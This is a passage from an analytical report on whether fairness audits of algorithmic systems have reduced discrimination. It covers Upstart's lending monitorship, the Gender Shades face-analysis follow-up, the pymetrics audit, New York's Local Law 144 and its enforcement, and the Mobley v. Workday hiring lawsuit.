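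Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate an alternative model had to be. The monitor estimated that the average error of Upstart's existing model could easily vary by 10 points, on the company's confidential scale, from one sample of borrowers to another. It wanted Upstart to accept any alternative whose average error was within that range. For example, if the existing model's error was 500, the monitor would consider an alternative with an error of 508 acceptable.

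Upstart instead compares two models on the same samples. This detects an alternative that is three points worse on every sample, even if both models' errors vary by much more than that between samples. Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, but the monitor was asking whether such a small difference matters to a company that already accepts larger variation. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This single comparison supports the monitor's position. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

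The dispute matters because, in the monitor's experience, less discriminatory credit models are often slightly less accurate. Developers choose the original model for its accuracy, so few alternatives will match it exactly. The monitor's experience is less encouraging than the results from public datasets, where retraining often reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy may rarely or never adopt an alternative, even after a careful search.

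Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Before the monitoring began, it had stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance exam scores. It improved the disparity tests it runs before each model update and adopted the monitor's 0.90 threshold for starting a search. But it planned to use its newest search method only when the approval ratio was below 0.80. Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitoring therefore showed that Upstart improved its procedures, but not that Black applicants' chances of getting a loan improved.

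Upstart also proposed offering lower interest rates in disadvantaged neighbourhoods through a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows for groups that lenders have underserved. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the plan. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged such programmes, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

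Federal pressure on lenders to look for alternatives has weakened too. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules, and two organisations sued over those changes in October 2026. Demands for a less discriminatory model may now come mainly from private claimants, who seldom get the access that Upstart gave its monitor.

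## Whether audits have reduced discriminatory outcomes

The Upstart monitorship improved the company's procedures but did not show that Black applicants became more likely to get a loan. Much of the evidence on audits has the same gap. People who say that audits work may mean one of four things: that organisations carry them out, that auditors find disparities, that developers then change their systems, or that fewer people suffer discrimination. Researchers can check the first claim by counting reports, but to check the last they need to know what happened to real applicants and what would have happened to them without the audit.

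An audit does not guarantee less discrimination. An auditor may miss a disparity because the records contain too little data, or may find one that the company ignores. An organisation can also change its system in good faith and still fail to make it fair, as Amsterdam did with its welfare software.

### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that audits change systems comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

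All three companies soon released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same rate, follow-up | Error rate for everyone, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
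| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The named companies improved most for the group that the audit had publicised, and did so within months. This makes it plausible that the publicity caused the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't prove it, because the researchers tested those two only once. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% at the time of the first audit, it would have fallen by about as much as Microsoft's without anyone naming the company. The researchers also chose which companies to name, so the two sets of companies may have differed from the start. A company that knew how the researchers had collected their photographs could also have improved more on similar faces than on others.

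The test measured errors in labelling photographs of members of parliament, not decisions about people. A wrong label does harm only when somebody acts on it, and neither audit examined how the programs were used. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that systems changed after a public audit, but it does not show how many people suffered discrimination before or afterwards.

### An audit that the vendor paid for

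pymetrics sold hiring software that asked applicants to play short computer games and compared their play with that of a client's successful employees. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for pymetrics.

The auditors could read pymetrics' source code, which outsiders rarely see. The company said it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it. The auditors examined whether the code did this correctly, whether the models used demographic data as inputs, and whether an employee could bypass the safeguards by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that the company was broadly doing what it claimed.

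This finding is narrow, but useful to a client who would otherwise have had to take the vendor's word. The audit didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, which an employer would have to show if the software had a disparate impact. It also didn't track whom the clients hired. Because pymetrics had adopted the four-fifths check before the audit, a good result couldn't show that the audit had made the software fairer.

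### New York's audit law

A company that volunteers for an audit probably expects to do well. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was meant to reach companies that wouldn't volunteer too. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability.

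Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers that published bad results, and employers to demand better tools from vendors.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers five months after the law took effect and searched for the documents that 391 employers had to post if the law covered them. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

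Nobody can calculate a rate of law-breaking from those low figures. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives a program's score 51% of the weight, but not if it gives the score 49% and a recruiter's opinion 51%. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. If only 20 of the 391 employers were covered, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 were covered, compliance would be 9%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, that it has no such tool, or that the students failed to find the right web page.

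Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing one, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 would help a claimant with the first step of such a suit. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

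### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found that 96% of those in their smaller collection were above 0.8. An audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have a 52% chance of including at least one below 0.8. The ratios in a real audit are not independent, but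 the calculation shows that both findings can be true.

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Audits under the law do report disparities, but several faults in the reports make the true figures hard to judge.

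The most common fault in the audits is missing data. In 83% of them, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants instead resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

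Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. No ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that was, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with the first group, but 0.84 if the auditor excludes the first group as too small and uses the second instead.

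For tools that give scores, the law requires audits to measure the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied and 50 of each scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. If the top 20 scores belonged to 15 men and five women, however, an employer that interviewed only those 20 applicants would be selecting women at a third of the rate for men.

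Many audits also use data on other employers' applicants. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably included results from the same underlying analyses. When there is too little real data, the law allows test data instead, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of those auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group, so such a test would give any tool a good result.

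Companies made large claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

Yearly audits have made it hard to tell whether a tool is improving. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, and employers sometimes replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool between reports. A better ratio in the second year might come from a better tool, a different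 set of employers in the pool or a different batch of applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective.

The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. No court or hearing had confirmed them. The companies came from lists that academic and civil-liberties researchers had made of employers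 with published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had published none, where the more serious breaches would be.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. It told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline as if they were complaining about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore little evidence that employers obey the law, especially since many applicants would not know that software had assessed them.

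*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and examine posted audits more carefully. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also carried out the audits with duplicated results. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

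Enforcement may now be getting stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale describes a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and expects the department to be more aggressive across its work. Stricter enforcement would raise the number of audits, but it would not by itself improve what the law requires auditors to measure.

### Duties outside New York

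The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach than a yearly table of ratios. It classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to check their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they reduce discrimination.

U.S. federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory that makes an impact ratio matter. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion and the lending agencies' retreat from the theory followed. In a 2025 analysis, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted few or no new federal disparate-impact cases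 against AI tools, but more cases from state agencies and private groups of applicants.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, only requires an employer to publish its figures, whatever they show. In Connecticut, SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from defending themselves against discrimination claims by saying that AI made the decision, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

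### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, filed in February 2023, is the largest test of whether job applicants can hold a software vendor responsible. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected for every one, sometimes within hours. His résumé mentions Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff, so that it repeats old hiring patterns. Workday denies this. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) summarises both sides in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

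Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, has dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. Workday sells software and doesn't employ the applicants, so she first had to decide whether employment law applies to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited people. But she accepted that it could be its customers' agent if they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. This could matter a good deal because Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, while vendors usually build and maintain the tools.

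In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective action against Workday, which people must opt into, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged discrimination came from its California headquarters. She let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. An audit under the New York law would not look for disability discrimination. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under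 the federal age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. The suit concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to say whether the software caused the disparities, and didn't analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over don't include it.

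Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a poor test of the feature's effect because rejection is the usual result everywhere. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. If a feature cut a person's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, employers without it would turn down 92 of every 100 applications and employers with it would turn down 96. A few people's accounts of their rejections could not reveal that difference.

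The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, members of the age-discrimination collective would have to sue individually. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did, and says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

### Why better audit results need not mean less discrimination

The three kinds of audit support the four claims to very different degrees.

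| Claim | Public audit of face analysis | Audit paid for by pymetrics | New York's required audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations carry out audits | Certain | Certain | Certain for some employers; the share is unknown |
| Auditors find disparities | Strong evidence | The auditors mainly checked the company's own procedure | Good evidence, but with large gaps in the data |
| Developers change their systems | Strong evidence of change; moderate evidence that the audit caused it | Little evidence | Little evidence, because the yearly reports are so hard to compare |
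| Fewer people suffer discrimination | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The charging tool that hides race from prosecutors offers some further support for the third claim, since its developers used their own tests to find and fix most of its failures. But repairing a tool doesn't necessarily make outcomes fairer. Suppose an employer's software selects 60% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.70. After an audit reports this, the employer lowers the threshold, and the software now selects 90% of men and 81% of women, a ratio of 0.90. If recruiters then hire the same people from the longer list as they would have before, the next audit will show a much better ratio even though no more women have been hired.

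Local Law 144 could also have reduced discrimination in ways the published audits don't show. Some employers may have dropped a bad tool, or pressed the vendor to fix it, before the first audit. An employer that went back to using recruiters would publish nothing, so researchers couldn't tell from the audits whether the recruiters were fairer than the software or less fair. The published figures start when the law took effect, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

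### A study that could settle the question

A city could test whether audits reduce discrimination by introducing an audit law in stages. It would first require every employer to register its hiring tools, including tools it thinks the law doesn't cover. It would then choose half of the employers at random to begin audits a year before the others. Because the halves would be chosen at random, a general improvement in software or a change in the job market should affect both alike. The Gender Shades follow-up lacked this kind of comparison.

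Employers in both halves would have to record who applied, whom the software selected, whom they hired, and each applicant's race, sex, age and relevant qualifications, for the year before and the year after. The researchers would count each employer in its randomly assigned half even if it stopped using its tool, because an audit law might work by driving employers away from bad tools. Cowgill's experiment with software engineers shows that a company can randomise how it screens applicants and follow them to interview, but the experiment compared a model with human screeners, not audited employers with unaudited ones.

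Vendors would complicate the design. If a vendor improved its tool because of an audit in the first half, its customers in the second half would get the improved version too, and the two halves would look alike even though the law had worked. The city could randomise vendors instead of employers, but Gerchick and colleagues counted only 22 vendors in their collection, which is a small number for an experiment.

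Records of selection and hiring would show whether disparities had changed, but a disparity is not always discrimination. The researchers could therefore also run a correspondence test, which needs no access to anyone's software. If audits halved the 2.1-point penalty that Kline, Rose and Walters found for distinctively Black names, the gap in contact rates would be 1.05 points smaller at audited employers than at the others. Suppose that employers normally answer a quarter of applications. To detect the change four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applications needed with each type of name in each half is about:

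4 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (2.8 / 0.0105)² ≈ 53,000

With two types of name and two halves, the total is about 213,000 applications, more than twice the roughly 83,000 that Kline and colleagues sent. Sending both versions to the same vacancy would reduce the total somewhat. The study would be expensive, and it would still miss discrimination that works through career breaks or medical leave. Researchers would need the employers' records to detect that.

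The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To show whether hiring has become fairer, the study will also need to follow applicants the software rejected, since they never became employees.
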